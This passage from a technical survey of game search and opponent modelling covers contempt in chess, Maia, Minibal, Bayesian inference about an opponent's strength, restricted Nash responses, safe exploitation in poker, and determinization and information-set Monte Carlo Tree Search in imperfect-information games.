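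Monte Carlo Tree Search tolerated much larger errors. The table shows its win rates with three ways of handling the opponent. One of the possible opponents was a cautious rule-based player that attacked only at ten to one.

| What the search assumed about the opponent | Against the cautious player | Against tree search without a model | Average over all opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is the cautious player | 56.6% | 45.8% | 51.3% |
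| It gives no new orders | 49.6% | 50.0% | 53.4% |
| It also uses tree search | 49.0% | 52.2% | 54.5% |

The specialised model did best against the player it described and worst against the rest. Assuming a competent opponent worked best on average, though the differences were small. Each pair played 500 matches, all of the same game, so the ranking could be different in other games.

### Chess programs against weaker players

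Chess programs have long used a much simpler adjustment, called *contempt*. The search normally scores a draw as 0, but a program can score it as slightly bad against a weaker opponent and slightly good against a stronger one. Van den Herik and colleagues note that chess programs in the 1970s already accepted draws against stronger players even when half a pawn ahead, and declined them against weaker players even when slightly behind.

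Contempt requires only an estimate of the difference in strength. A player rated 200 Elo points above the opponent gives up roughly a quarter of a point by agreeing to a draw in a level position. But contempt doesn't help the program find positions where this particular opponent is likely to err, and it loses points if the opponent turns out to be stronger than expected.

A model of human play can help a planner exploit a person's weaknesses. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the *Maia* programs, neural networks that predict the move a person would play, including bad moves. Nine of them were trained on online chess games, each on players of a different rating level from about 1100 to 1900. The networks chose the same move as the human about half the time, more often than Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero did, and each was most accurate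 for players near its own level. They predicted better without search, which tends to find moves that people miss.

A program that can predict human moves still needs a way to exploit them. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) combined strong chess programs with Maia models of weaker players. In one of its chess variants, each side was a team of a strong program and a weak one, and a coin flip decided which teammate made the next move. Teams whose strong program planned for the weak players' mistakes beat teams with a conventional strong program, although the conventional program was better at ordinary chess.

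The most striking examples are bots built on Leela that start without a knight, a rook or even the queen. On the website Lichess, they win many fast games against strong human players. A perfect opponent would win easily from such a position. As in the five-counter game, a program that assumes perfect replies therefore rates almost every move as lost, and can hardly distinguish a hopeless move from one that gives a human problems.

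*Search-contempt* (2025) describes a way to make that distinction in Monte Carlo Tree Search. At positions where the opponent moves, the search stops improving the opponent's choices after a set number of visits. It then samples from the replies it has explored, in proportion to how often it visited each one. The simulated opponent therefore keeps making the mistakes of a short search, even if the planner thinks for much longer. The paper reports a large gain in strength when a program starts with a material disadvantage.

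### Adjusting the level without a model

Designers may also want a strong program to give a weaker player a close game instead of exploiting every weakness. Some programs do this by searching less when they are ahead. AlphaDDA sets the number of simulations according to its estimate of the position, but its designers have to tune it with many games against opponents of the right strength.

In their paper on Minibal, Cohen-Solal and Cazenave propose changing the goal of the search instead. Their first version chooses the move whose value is closest to zero, assuming the opponent plays its best replies. The second prefers the smallest positive value and accepts a negative value only if no positive one is available. If the possible moves are worth 0.8, 0.1 and −0.05, the first version plays the move worth −0.05 and the second plays the one worth 0.1.

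Neither version needs information about the opponent. When the opponent makes a mistake, the program picks a move that gives back most of the advantage it gained. Against a stronger opponent, the second version tries to avoid losing.

Cohen-Solal and Cazenave tested both versions in seven board games, including chess and international draughts. The programs had strong evaluation functions and 20 seconds per move, while their opponents had weak evaluation functions and one second per move.

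| Program's goal | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Value closest to zero | 1% | 30% | 69% |
| Smallest positive value | 21% | 54% | 24% |

The first version lost most of its games, usually by a small margin. The researchers suspect that it too often chose slightly losing positions, from which even a weak opponent could win. The second version was almost perfectly balanced.

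The balance was worse against a much weaker opponent, a Monte Carlo program with no evaluation function. With a win counted as 100 and a loss as −100, the second version averaged 38 against it, while the ordinary program averaged 100. A person might also notice that the second version sometimes passes up a certain win for a move it rates as only slightly winning. Making it take every win it could prove raised its average in the main test from −3 to about 10. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave have not yet tested the method on people, who may make different mistakes from the weak programs it played.

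## How should a planner act when the opponent's ability is unknown?

Unlike Cohen-Solal and Cazenave's balancing programs, a planner designed to get the best result needs information about the opponent's strength. It usually has to choose a move before that strength is certain.

### Beliefs about the opponent

Suppose the planner can either set a trap or play a safe move worth 0. The trap is worth 1 if the opponent misses it and −1 if the opponent refutes it. A strong opponent always finds the refutation, and a weak one finds it 30% of the time.

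Against a weak opponent, the trap is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If *q* is the probability that the opponent is strong, the trap is worth

$$0.4\,(1-q)-q = 0.4-1.4\,q,$$

which is positive only if *q* is below about 29%. A planner that puts *q* at 25% expects to gain 0.05 and should set the trap.

Now suppose the opponent first finds a difficult move elsewhere on the board, one that a strong player always finds and a weak player finds 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the planner multiplies the probability of each type by the chance that this type would have played the move, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

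$$q'=\frac{0.25\times 1}{0.25\times 1+0.75\times 0.3}\approx 0.53.$$

The trap is now worth about −0.34, so the planner should play safe. A single good move has reversed the choice.

If the opponent had missed the move, the planner would have become certain that the opponent was weak, because strong players never miss in this model. One mistake doesn't justify certainty, since masters blunder too. If the model assumed that strong players miss such moves 5% of the time, *q* would fall to about 2% instead of 0, and later evidence could raise it again.

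People make similar inferences. Rampal (2020), in *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, studied a game in which players who knew how to guarantee a win could instead try for a larger prize, which they would get only if the opponent made a mistake. Expert players took advantage of inexperienced opponents whether Rampal told them about the inexperience or they had to infer it from the opponent's earlier play.

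### Opponents that hide their strength

A strong opponent can exploit the planner's reasoning by pretending to be weak. Suppose that missing the difficult move lowers the opponent's payoff by only 0.1. If the opponent misses it on purpose, the planner takes the opponent for a weak player and sets the trap, which the opponent refutes to win 1. If the opponent finds the move, the planner plays safe and the opponent gets 0. Pretending to be weak therefore leaves the opponent 0.9 better off.

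A planner that expects strong opponents to make mistakes on purpose should treat a mistake as less evidence that the opponent is weak. How much less depends on how often strong opponents pretend. If weak opponents do their best, then in equilibrium strong opponents miss the move on purpose 64% of the time. After a miss, the probability that the opponent is strong is about 23%, so the planner sets the trap. After a good move, it is exactly 2/7, where the trap and the safe move are equally good. The planner then sets the trap 90% of the time, so a strong opponent gains and loses nothing by pretending.

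Against opponents who never pretend to be weak, the planner gains 0.21 on average from the choice between the trap and the safe move. In this equilibrium it gains 0.05, the same as it would expect without having seen any move. Watching the opponent therefore no longer helps the planner, except that a strong opponent loses 0.1 with each deliberate miss.

Small mistakes are poor evidence that an opponent is weak, because a strong player might make them on purpose to gain more later. A mistake is much better evidence when it loses more than the opponent could win back.

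### Interactive POMDPs

The general model for this kind of reasoning builds on the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), which describes a single decision-maker that cannot see the state of the world directly. The decision-maker assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation, and chooses actions with the best expected result. Sometimes the best action is one that mainly provides information, such as a low-risk test of the opponent's skill.

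*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) extends POMDPs to several agents. In an *interactive POMDP*, the planner also has beliefs about the other agents' abilities, preferences, intended actions and beliefs. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) defines the states over which a planner *i* reasons as

$$IS_{i,0}=S,\qquad IS_{i,l}=S\times M_{j,l-1}.$$

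*S* is the set of physical states, such as board positions, and *M*<sub>*j*,*l*−1</sub> is the set of possible models of the other agent *j*. The number *l* is the planner's level. At level 0, the planner has no model of the other agent. At level 1, its models describe agents that don't model the planner, at level 2, they describe agents at level 1, and so on.

In the trap example, a state consists of a position and a type of opponent, strong or weak. A planner that assumes every mistake is genuine is at level 1. An opponent that deceives this planner is at level 2, because it has to predict how the planner will update its beliefs. To expect the deception, a planner must be at level 3. The nesting has to stop somewhere, and an opponent one level above the planner can still deceive it. The M\* algorithm nests models in a similar way but doesn't assign probabilities to them.

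The computation needed to plan at higher levels grows quickly, so researchers use sampling. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) uses it to estimate how far ahead a person plans when dealing with a partner. In its model, both partners choose actions by the quantal response formula, and each assumes the other does too.

### Limiting the damage from a wrong prediction

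All these methods depend on the planner's initial probabilities. A planner that doesn't fully trust them can *hedge*, giving up some expected gain to limit the loss if they are wrong.

Suppose the planner expects its opponent in rock-paper-scissors to throw rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always throwing paper then wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average score of 0.25 per round. But if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, the planner loses every round. The simplest hedge is to throw paper with probability *p* and otherwise play the equilibrium strategy, which throws each move equally often. This gains an average of *p*/4 per round if the prediction is right and loses an average of *p* in the worst case.

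A better hedge never throws scissors, the planner's worst throw against this opponent.

| Planner's strategy | Average if the prediction is right | Average in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Paper with probability 1/3, otherwise equilibrium | 0.083 | −0.33 |
| Rock with probability 1/3, paper with probability 2/3 | 0.167 | −0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The two middle strategies have the same worst case, but the second gains twice as much. Adding rock protects the planner against scissors, while the simple mixture sometimes plays scissors, which loses on average to the predicted opponent.

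### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found a general way to compute good hedges. They change the game so that the opponent must follow the planner's model with probability *p* and can otherwise play whatever it likes. The planner's equilibrium strategy in the changed game is the *restricted Nash response*. In a zero-sum game, it is the strategy σ that maximizes

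$$p\,u(\sigma,\text{model})+(1-p)\min_{\tau}u(\sigma,\tau),$$

where *u* is the planner's average payoff and τ is any strategy the opponent could choose.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, the planner should play the equilibrium strategy if *p* is below 2/3, throw rock a third of the time and paper otherwise if *p* is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always throw paper if *p* is higher. Mixing paper with the equilibrium strategy is never the best choice. Johanson and colleagues proved that a restricted Nash response does at least as well against the model as any strategy that is no more exploitable. A designer can therefore choose an acceptable level of risk and adjust *p* to match.

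They tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The game has about 10<sup>18</sup> states, which they reduced to about 6 billion by treating similar hands as identical. To model each opposing program, they typically recorded 5 million hands of its play. They then computed a best response to each model, and a restricted Nash response with an exploitability of about 100 millibets per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of the small bet used in the early rounds, and a player who always folds loses 750 millibets per hand.

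The table shows winnings in millibets per hand. Each average covers the same eight programs, including the one the strategy was meant to beat.

| Program modelled | Equilibrium strategy against it | Best response against it | Best response, average | Restricted response against it | Restricted response, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
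| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

The best responses won the most against the programs they targeted, but lost on average. The restricted responses won less against the very weak programs A60 and A80, though still several times as much as the equilibrium strategy did. All four restricted responses had positive averages, and two of them beat the equilibrium strategy's average of 56.

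The winnings of restricted responses also fell less when the opponent model was slightly wrong. S1239 and S1399 are similar programs. Against S1239, the best response to S1239 won 106, but the best response to S1399 won only 75. The corresponding restricted responses won 111 and 105.

Johanson and colleagues then built a player that didn't know which opponent it faced. It had four strategies, each designed against a different program, and chose among them with UCB1, the slot-machine rule that UCT uses. In matches of 1,000 hands against two programs that had not been used in the design, it won more than the equilibrium strategy did if the four were restricted responses, but did poorly if they were best responses. Two programs are a small test. The limit of 100 millibets on losses also applies to the simplified game, so the strategies could lose more in real hold'em.

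Other researchers have adapted the idea to games that aren't zero-sum. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) gives each opponent its own probability of following its model, so it also covers games with several players. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini combine the planner's confidence in a prediction with a separate limit on the risk it will accept.

### Mistakes beyond the search depth

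In large games, a planner can't compute a whole restricted response in advance and has to search during play. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* describes a search that can be set anywhere between equilibrium play and full exploitation, with a proven limit on its exploitability. But searches that stop at a fixed depth have usually assumed that the opponent plays perfectly beyond that depth, so they can't exploit mistakes it makes there.

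*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) illustrates the problem with a version of Battleships in which each player hides a single-cell ship on a 2 by 2 board, then the players take turns shooting. One opponent always shoots at the top left corner last, so the planner should hide its ship there. A search that covers only the placement of the ships cannot discover this, because it evaluates each placement as if the later shots will be sensible.

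At the depth limit, their method lets each player choose among a few complete strategies for the rest of the game. As in a restricted Nash response, the opponent must keep following the model in one branch and can choose freely in the other.

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the side that shoots first would average 0.25 when both sides play perfectly. Against the predictable opponent, the older method averaged 0.25 when it looked one or two opponent moves ahead, and 1 when it looked three ahead. The new method averaged 1 at every depth. Both methods had the correct model and fully trusted it.

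They also tested the methods in Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game. Against an opponent that only checked or folded in the first round and only bet or called in the second, the new method won 2.3 chips per hand and the old one won 1. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, the difference was much smaller, at 2.54 chips to 2.48. Looking beyond the depth limit therefore helps most when the opponent's main weaknesses appear late in the game. The small set of later strategies kept the method from finding a completely unexploitable strategy in Leduc, even with no weight on the model.

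### Risking only what the opponent gives away

A planner that uses a restricted Nash response accepts a possible loss from the first round. With *safe exploitation*, it instead guarantees at least the value of the game on average over a whole match. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) showed in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* that a planner can keep this guarantee while departing from equilibrium play, by tracking how much the opponent's mistakes have given away and never risking more than that.

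A planner can safely risk only its expected gain from the opponent's mistakes, not its winnings so far. In rock-paper-scissors, a planner using the equilibrium strategy wins a third of its rounds by luck. If it always threw paper in the round after a win, an opponent who knew this would throw scissors, and the planner would lose an average of 1/3 of a point over two rounds.

The planner can't safely exploit the opponent who favours rock, because the equilibrium strategy averages 0 against every throw and so provides no expected gain to risk. Suppose a player can also throw nothing, which loses to every throw. If the opponent does this once, the planner gains a point it can risk. For the next three rounds, it could throw rock a third of the time and paper otherwise, risking a loss of 1/3 of a point per round on average.

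Ganzfried and Sandholm tested safe methods in Kuhn poker, a three-card game. The more aggressive ones earned more than a player that adapted only by switching between equilibrium strategies. Against strong opponents who adapted, all the safe methods did better than an unrestricted best response.

In large games nobody knows the exact equilibrium, so the planner starts from a strategy that an opponent could exploit a little. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, therefore use that strategy's worst-case payoff as the guarantee. The planner may exploit the opponent as long as its own expected payoff never falls below that level.

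In poker, players who fold don't show their cards, so many mistakes stay hidden. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) studies how much of this hidden play a planner can uncover without giving up its guarantee.

### Checking each strategy before playing it

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, limit the loss per hand instead. Their program records how often the opponent takes each action in different kinds of situations. It treats a deviation from equilibrium as real only if the deviation exceeds ten percentage points with high confidence. It then models the opponent with the smallest deviation that fits the data and computes restricted responses with different values of *p*. Before playing a response, the program searches the whole game tree for that response's worst-case loss and rejects the response if the loss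 exceeds a fixed limit.

In Leduc hold'em, the budget was 0.15 chips per hand. A simple mixture of equilibrium play and a best response, based on the same data, could lose 2.04. Li and Huang's program stayed within the budget in all three games they tested. Across 24 scripted opponents in Leduc, it also gained 6.2 times as much as a method that waited for strong evidence before switching to full exploitation.

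An opponent that hides its strength can still mislead the planner about which weaknesses to exploit, but this check prevents it from winning more than the budget per hand on average. The calculation requires searching the whole game, so it works only in small games. In a larger version of Leduc, short matches also gave the planner too little data to confirm many weaknesses.

### When the true opponent is not on the list

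A planner that keeps updating its probabilities might seem certain to learn the truth eventually. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, shows that this can fail if the true opponent is missing from the planner's list. Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors throws everything equally often, and the planner starts by giving equal probability to three models:

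| Model | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The average of the three models is exactly the opponent's strategy, but after 300 rounds with 100 throws of each kind, the planner assigns 99.8% probability to model A, the one that makes these throws most likely. It therefore always throws scissors and expects to win 0.2 points per round. It actually averages 0, and an opponent that switched to rock would beat it every time. The 99.8% probability shows only that A fits the throws better than B and C do.

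Ganzfried searches the whole range of possible strategies for the one most probable given the observations. He compared this with list-based methods in Kuhn poker, over 3,000 hands against each of 100 randomly generated opponents. The amounts are in dollars per hand at the end of the match.

| Planner | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| Best equilibrium strategy for each opponent | 0.173 |
| Lists of ten sampled strategies, three methods | 0.537 to 0.557 |
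| Search over all strategies | 0.573 |
| Perfect knowledge of the opponent | 0.576 |

The new method came very close to the maximum, but the short lists also achieved most of the gain over equilibrium play. The new method's advantage could be larger in games where ten strategies cover less of what an opponent might do. Ganzfried proved that the estimate approaches the true strategy if the planner keeps making observations that reveal it, but a planner that always plays its current best response may not make those observations. The proof also assumes that the opponent never changes its strategy, so it does not cover an opponent that pretends to be weak at first.

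Another option is to keep a set of possible opponent strategies instead of a single model. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* uses a set that contains the true strategy with high probability. The planner's expected payoff then stays above the minimax value with high probability, and the planner can exploit the opponent once it has seen enough of the opponent's play.

### Adding "none of these" to the list

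Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2023), in *Opponent-model search in games with incomplete information*, give the planner a probability *p*<sub>∞</sub> that the opponent follows none of its models. It then assumes the worst about such an opponent, and chooses the strategy with the highest value of

$$(1-p_\infty)\,u(\sigma,\text{model})+p_\infty\min_{\tau}u(\sigma,\tau).$$

If the planner can randomize, this is the restricted Nash response with *p* = 1 − *p*<sub>∞</sub>. Interpreting *p* as the planner's confidence that its model is right makes *p* easier to choose.

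The example can be described as a small card game. The opponent holds a card from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and says "low" or "high". After "low", the planner bets either that the card is 1, 2 or 3, or that it is 4 or 5. After "high", it bets either that the card is 1 or 2, or that it is 3, 4 or 5. The planner models the opponent as honest, saying "low" with 1 or 2, "high" with 4 or 5, and either one with equal probability with 3.

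A planner that believes the opponent bets on 1, 2 or 3 after "low" and on 3, 4 or 5 after "high". It always wins against an honest opponent, but only a fifth of the time against one that lies about every card except 3. A planner that chooses between the two bets with a coin flip wins half the time against any opponent. The planner should therefore believe the opponent as long as *p*<sub>∞</sub> is at most 5/8. This threshold is surprisingly high because the planner can gain so much in this game if the model is right.

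In the trap example, the planner can tolerate much less doubt about whether the opponent fits one of the listed types. The worst unlisted opponent always refutes the trap, so the planner must treat an unlisted opponent as strong. If the planner thinks there is a 25% chance that the opponent is strong, a further 4% chance that it fits neither type is enough to make the safe move better.

The planner can't update *p*<sub>∞</sub> by Bayes' rule in the usual way, because that requires knowing how likely an unlisted opponent is to make each move, and the method makes no assumptions about that. In practice, the planner could become more cautious when the opponent keeps making moves that are unlikely under every listed model.

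### Moves the planner has not imagined

A planner that assumes the worst still considers only the moves in its game tree. Suppose that in the five-counter game the planner believes nobody may take more than three counters, but the opponent is allowed to take four. The planner takes one counter, the winning move under the rules it knows, and the opponent takes the remaining four and wins. A larger *p*<sub>∞</sub> wouldn't have helped, because that reply wasn't in the planner's game tree.

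If the planner suspects that the opponent may be allowed to take four, it can add an opponent type with that ability and assign it a probability. Game theorists use the term *games with unawareness* for situations in which a player hasn't thought of a move at all. Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo model these with several game trees, one for the real game and others for the games the players believe they are playing. A player's strategy can use only the tree the player knows about, and an unexpected move can reveal a larger one.

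A player can also suspect that it has overlooked something without knowing what. Halpern and Rêgo represent this with an extra placeholder move, whose value the player guesses. The placeholder affects the decision only if an unknown reply is more likely or more harmful after some of the player's moves than after others. For example, the danger is greater after a move that gives the opponent many more turns than after one that ends the game at once.

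Chess and Go programs know every move the opponent could make, because they know the rules. In settings such as security patrols, analysts have to list the possible attacks themselves, and they can't calculate how much probability to give to an attack that nobody has thought of.

### Pursuit in orbit

Bowling and Veloso (2011), in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, distinguish physical limits on a player's ability, such as a robot's poor traction, from limits that designers introduce to make learning manageable. Either kind can leave a game without an equilibrium, as in rock-paper-scissors between players who cannot randomize. However, a guarantee that holds against an opponent with every option also holds against one with fewer.

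*Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games* (Eddy, Al-Husseini and Kochenderfer, 2026) simulates encounters between spacecraft with different amounts of thrust and propellant. In one game, a pursuer starts 300 metres from an evader and has 30 minutes to come within 10 metres of it. One of the pursuers used Monte Carlo Tree Search and wasn't given the evader's strategy. At each step of the tree, the search picked at random between two possible strategies, drifting without thrust and fleeing at full thrust.

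The table compares it with two other pursuers. One repeatedly calculates the manoeuvre that would reach the evader if the evader drifted. The other samples many sequences of manoeuvres and assumes that the evader flees. The figures are the percentage of encounters in which the pursuer caught the evader, averaged over 25 combinations of thrust and propellant.

| Evader | Intercept formula | Sampling planner that expects flight | Tree search with two evader strategies |
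|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Moves at random | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| Flees at full thrust | 46 | 51 | 45 |
| Plans ahead, expecting direct pursuit | 1 | 62 | 31 |
| Plans ahead, expecting a standard feedback controller | 27 | 42 | 32 |
| Uses tree search | 21 | 52 | 34 |

The tree search did well against drifting and random evaders but caught only about a third of those that planned ahead, none of which were on its list of evader strategies. The sampling planner did better against them, although it assumed a single evader strategy that was also wrong. A longer list might not have made the tree search do as well, because the two planners also search differently.

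Like probabilistic opponent-model search, the tree search does not use an evader's early manoeuvres to predict its later ones. If it updated its probabilities, it could stop planning for a drifting evader as soon as the evader fired its engines.

Whether evaders that planned ahead escaped also depended on their forecasts. The evader that forecast direct pursuit escaped the simpler pursuers, but the sampling planners usually caught it when it had less thrust than they did. The evader that forecast a feedback controller escaped the sampling planners if it had at least three quarters of their thrust, but the pursuer using the intercept formula caught it when it had half. Increasing the number of samples from 64 to 1,024 changed the capture rate by at most 15 percentage points, less than the choice of forecast did.

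In many encounters, neither the forecast nor the planning method mattered much, and the propellant supply usually decided the result. Against five of the six evaders in the main experiment, the choice between planners and simple control rules changed the capture rate by ten points or more in at most 15 of 90 combinations of thrust and propellant.

The choice of method mattered much more in a second game, in which a guard protects a point from an attacker. With equal thrust and propellant, the best simple guard stopped a planning attacker in 1% of encounters, and the best planning guard stopped it in 83%. Forecasting is easier in this game because every attacker that poses a threat has to approach the same point.

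## How does search work when the players cannot see everything?

In chess and Go, a program can work out the value of a position from the moves that follow it. In games with hidden information, such as poker, the value of a move also depends on what the opponent believes and on what the program would have done with different cards. A bluff is the simplest example.

### What is a bluff worth?

Suppose the planner gets a high or a low card with equal probability, and the opponent always has a middle card. Each has put one chip in the pot. The planner looks at its card and either checks or bets a second chip. If it checks, the player with the higher card wins the pot. If it bets, the opponent can fold and lose one chip, or call with a second chip. After a call, the player with the higher card gains two chips.

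Checking with the low card loses one chip. The payoff from betting with it depends on how often the planner does so. In the table, the planner always bets with the high card.

| How often the planner bets with the low card | Opponent's best reply to a bet | Low-card bet earns | High-card bet earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Fold | 1 | 1 |
| One time in three | Folding and calling are equally good | −1 if the opponent calls two bets in three | 1.67 if the opponent calls two bets in three |
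| Always | Call | −2 | 2 |

In the middle row, which is the Nash equilibrium, the planner averages a third of a chip per hand. A bluff would earn the most if the planner never bluffed, because the opponent would then fold to every bet. Bluffing also makes the high card more profitable, because the opponent has to call some bets. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026) describe this as the general difficulty that the value of a decision depends on what players would have done in situations that never arose.

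Ordinary minimax evaluates the position after each bet separately, so it lets the opponent call a bet made with a low card and fold to one made with a high card, even though the opponent cannot tell the two bets apart.

### Guessing the hidden cards

A common shortcut is to guess the hidden cards many times and search each guess as if everybody could see everything:

```
repeat until time runs out:
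    deal the hidden cards at random, consistent with what the planner has seen
    for each legal move:
        total[move] = total[move] + value of the next position with all cards visible
play the move with the highest total
```

Researchers call this *determinization*, or *perfect information Monte Carlo*. Its first big success was the bridge program GIB, which appeared in 1998. *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling* (Long, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2010) reports that GIB's creator called earlier bridge programs "hopelessly weak", and that by 2001 GIB played at roughly the level of human experts.

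Frank and Basin (1996), in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, showed that the method must play suboptimally for two reasons. Making more guesses does not fix either problem.

The first is *strategy fusion*. Suppose a coin lies under a cup. The planner can take half a point and leave, or name the side that faces up, scoring 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. It can also give up 0.1 points to look under the cup before answering.

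| Option | True value | Value in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Take half a point | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Name a side | 0 | 1 |
| Pay to look, then name a side | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The coin is visible in every guess, so the search always names the correct side. It combines "say heads when it is heads" and "say tails when it is tails" into a strategy that no player can follow without seeing the coin. It also never pays to look, because looking gains nothing when the coin is already visible. *Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse, 2012) cites as a standard criticism that the method never makes a move to gather or hide information.

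The same error occurs in bridge. *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) describes a hand where the search predicts winning all four spade tricks, because each guessed deal shows which opponent holds the queen. A real player has to choose which opponent to play for the queen and is right about half the time.

Strategy fusion can also make the search overestimate the opponent. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, 2024) adds an option to rock-paper-scissors that lets the first player leave and lose 0.6. Playing is worth 0, because the second player cannot see the first player's throw. But the search evaluates the game as if the second player can see the throw and win every time, so it chooses to leave. In the poker example, the search evaluates each bluff as if the opponent will call it, so it never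 bluffs. An opponent who folds to every bet can then limit the search's average winnings to 0, instead of a third of a chip.

The second error is *non-locality*, where the best move depends on a part of the game tree that the search never visits. Suppose only the opponent sees how a coin lands. The opponent can pass or stop the game, and stopping wins for the opponent on heads and loses on tails. After a pass, the planner wins by naming the coin correctly. An opponent who saw heads would have stopped and won, so after a pass the coin must show tails. But a search that starts after the pass leaves out the option to stop, so it samples heads half the time and rates both answers equally.

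### When guessing works anyway

Strategy fusion does not always lead to a bad move. If the sure option in the cup game lost half a point instead of earning half a point, and the planner could not look, the search would overestimate the value of naming a side, but naming a side would still be the right choice.

Long and colleagues tested which kinds of games suit the guessing method. They generated small artificial games, computed a near-perfect player for each, and had the method play against it. The method did worst when the last move usually decided the result. They attribute this to its calculations assuming that the cards will be visible later and the right choice can be made then, which makes early moves seem unimportant.

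The method did better in games that reveal hidden information quickly. Every card played in bridge or skat, a German card game, rules out many possible hands, while a bet in poker reveals no card. In skat, about 15% of games are still undecided with three tricks left. In 3,000 such endings, the method lost 0.42 tournament points per deal through errors, or about 0.06 when averaged over all deals. That adds up to about 11 points over a tournament of 180 deals, while luck alone typically changes the total by several hundred.

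### Delaying the guess

Cazenave and Ventos reduce both errors by recording which deals each line of play wins in, not just how often it wins. Suppose three deals are equally likely, and the opponent, who knows the deal, can steer the game to position D or E.

| Position | Planner's choice | Deal 1 | Deal 2 | Deal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | First | win | loss | loss |
| D | Second | loss | win | win |
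| E | First | win | loss | loss |
| E | Second | loss | loss | loss |

At D, the second choice wins in more deals than the first. But if the planner intends to make the second choice there, the opponent goes to D in deal 1 and to E in the other two deals, and the planner always loses. Making the first choice at both D and E wins in deal 1 whatever the opponent does. The αμ algorithm therefore keeps both of D's rows until it has combined them with E's. It assumes that the opponent can see every card, so it cannot plan a bluff.

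Arjonilla and colleagues instead delay making the cards visible during the search. Their program builds a small game covering the next few moves and uses the guessing method only at the end of it. Within this small game, players must act the same way in positions they cannot tell apart. The researchers prove that making the small game deeper never adds strategy fusion and, if the full game is finite, eventually removes it. But each extra move requires many more samples, so the program has to stop early. The method helped most in games where strategy fusion matters a lot.

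### One tree of information sets

Monte Carlo Tree Search can avoid much of the problem by building its tree out of information sets instead of positions. In the *information-set* version by Cowling and colleagues, each simulation guesses the hidden state and then follows only moves that are legal in that state, but all simulations share one tree and one set of averages. In the cup game, the tree has a single point for both sides of the coin. "Heads" and "tails" both average about 0 at that point, so the program correctly chooses to look first.

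Some of the opponent's moves are legal in only a few guesses, such as playing an ace. UCT would give such a move an enormous bonus, because its visits are so few compared with the visits to the position. The new rule replaces the total number of visits with *m*(*a*), the number of visits on which move *a* was available:

$$Q(a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln m(a)}{n(a)}}.$$

The method has three versions. The basic one assumes the planner sees every move the opponent makes. The second groups moves that look the same to the planner, but has to treat the opponent's choice among them as random. The third keeps a separate tree for each player, so the simulated opponent chooses sensibly using only what it can see.

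Cowling and colleagues tested these versions in the board game *Lord of the Rings: The Confrontation*, where players hide the identities of their pieces. All three versions did about equally well, and with the same number of simulations they beat the guessing method by a wide margin for one side but by only about four percentage points for the other. Part of the gain came from using one tree instead of one per guess. When the guessing method divided 10,000 simulations among 40 guesses, its trees were about four plies deep, while a single battle can take five.

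The new method also won in a version of four-in-a-row with invisible pieces. In *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game, it only matched the guessing method, because combining all possible hands in one tree gave each position far more moves to explore.

In all these tests, the program guessed among the possible hidden states with equal probability, whatever the opponent had done. It would still miss the clue when the opponent passes in the coin game. Cowling and colleagues argue that such clues are rare in the games they chose, but these clues are essential in poker.

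### When both players move at once

Simultaneous moves are a form of hidden information, since neither player knows what the other will do. The usual adaptation of UCT keeps separate averages for each player and has both choose a move at the same point in the tree.

Shafiei, Sturtevant and Schaeffer, in *Comparing UCT versus CFR in Simultaneous Games*, show that this can settle on the wrong strategy. Their example is a version of rock-paper-scissors with uneven payoffs. The table gives the points for the player who chooses the row, and the opponent gets 100 minus that number.

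| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| Paper | 75 | 50 | 45 |
| Scissors | 0 | 55 | 50 |

In the only equilibrium, each player throws rock 6.25% of the time, paper 62.5% and scissors 31.25%, and earns an average of 50 points per round. UCT instead ended up throwing each a third of the time. Its two simulated players had the same records and selection rule, so they kept making the same throw as each other. Both got 50 points whenever they did, so their records didn't favor a different throw. A real opponent who always threw rock against UCT's strategy would average 58.3 points.

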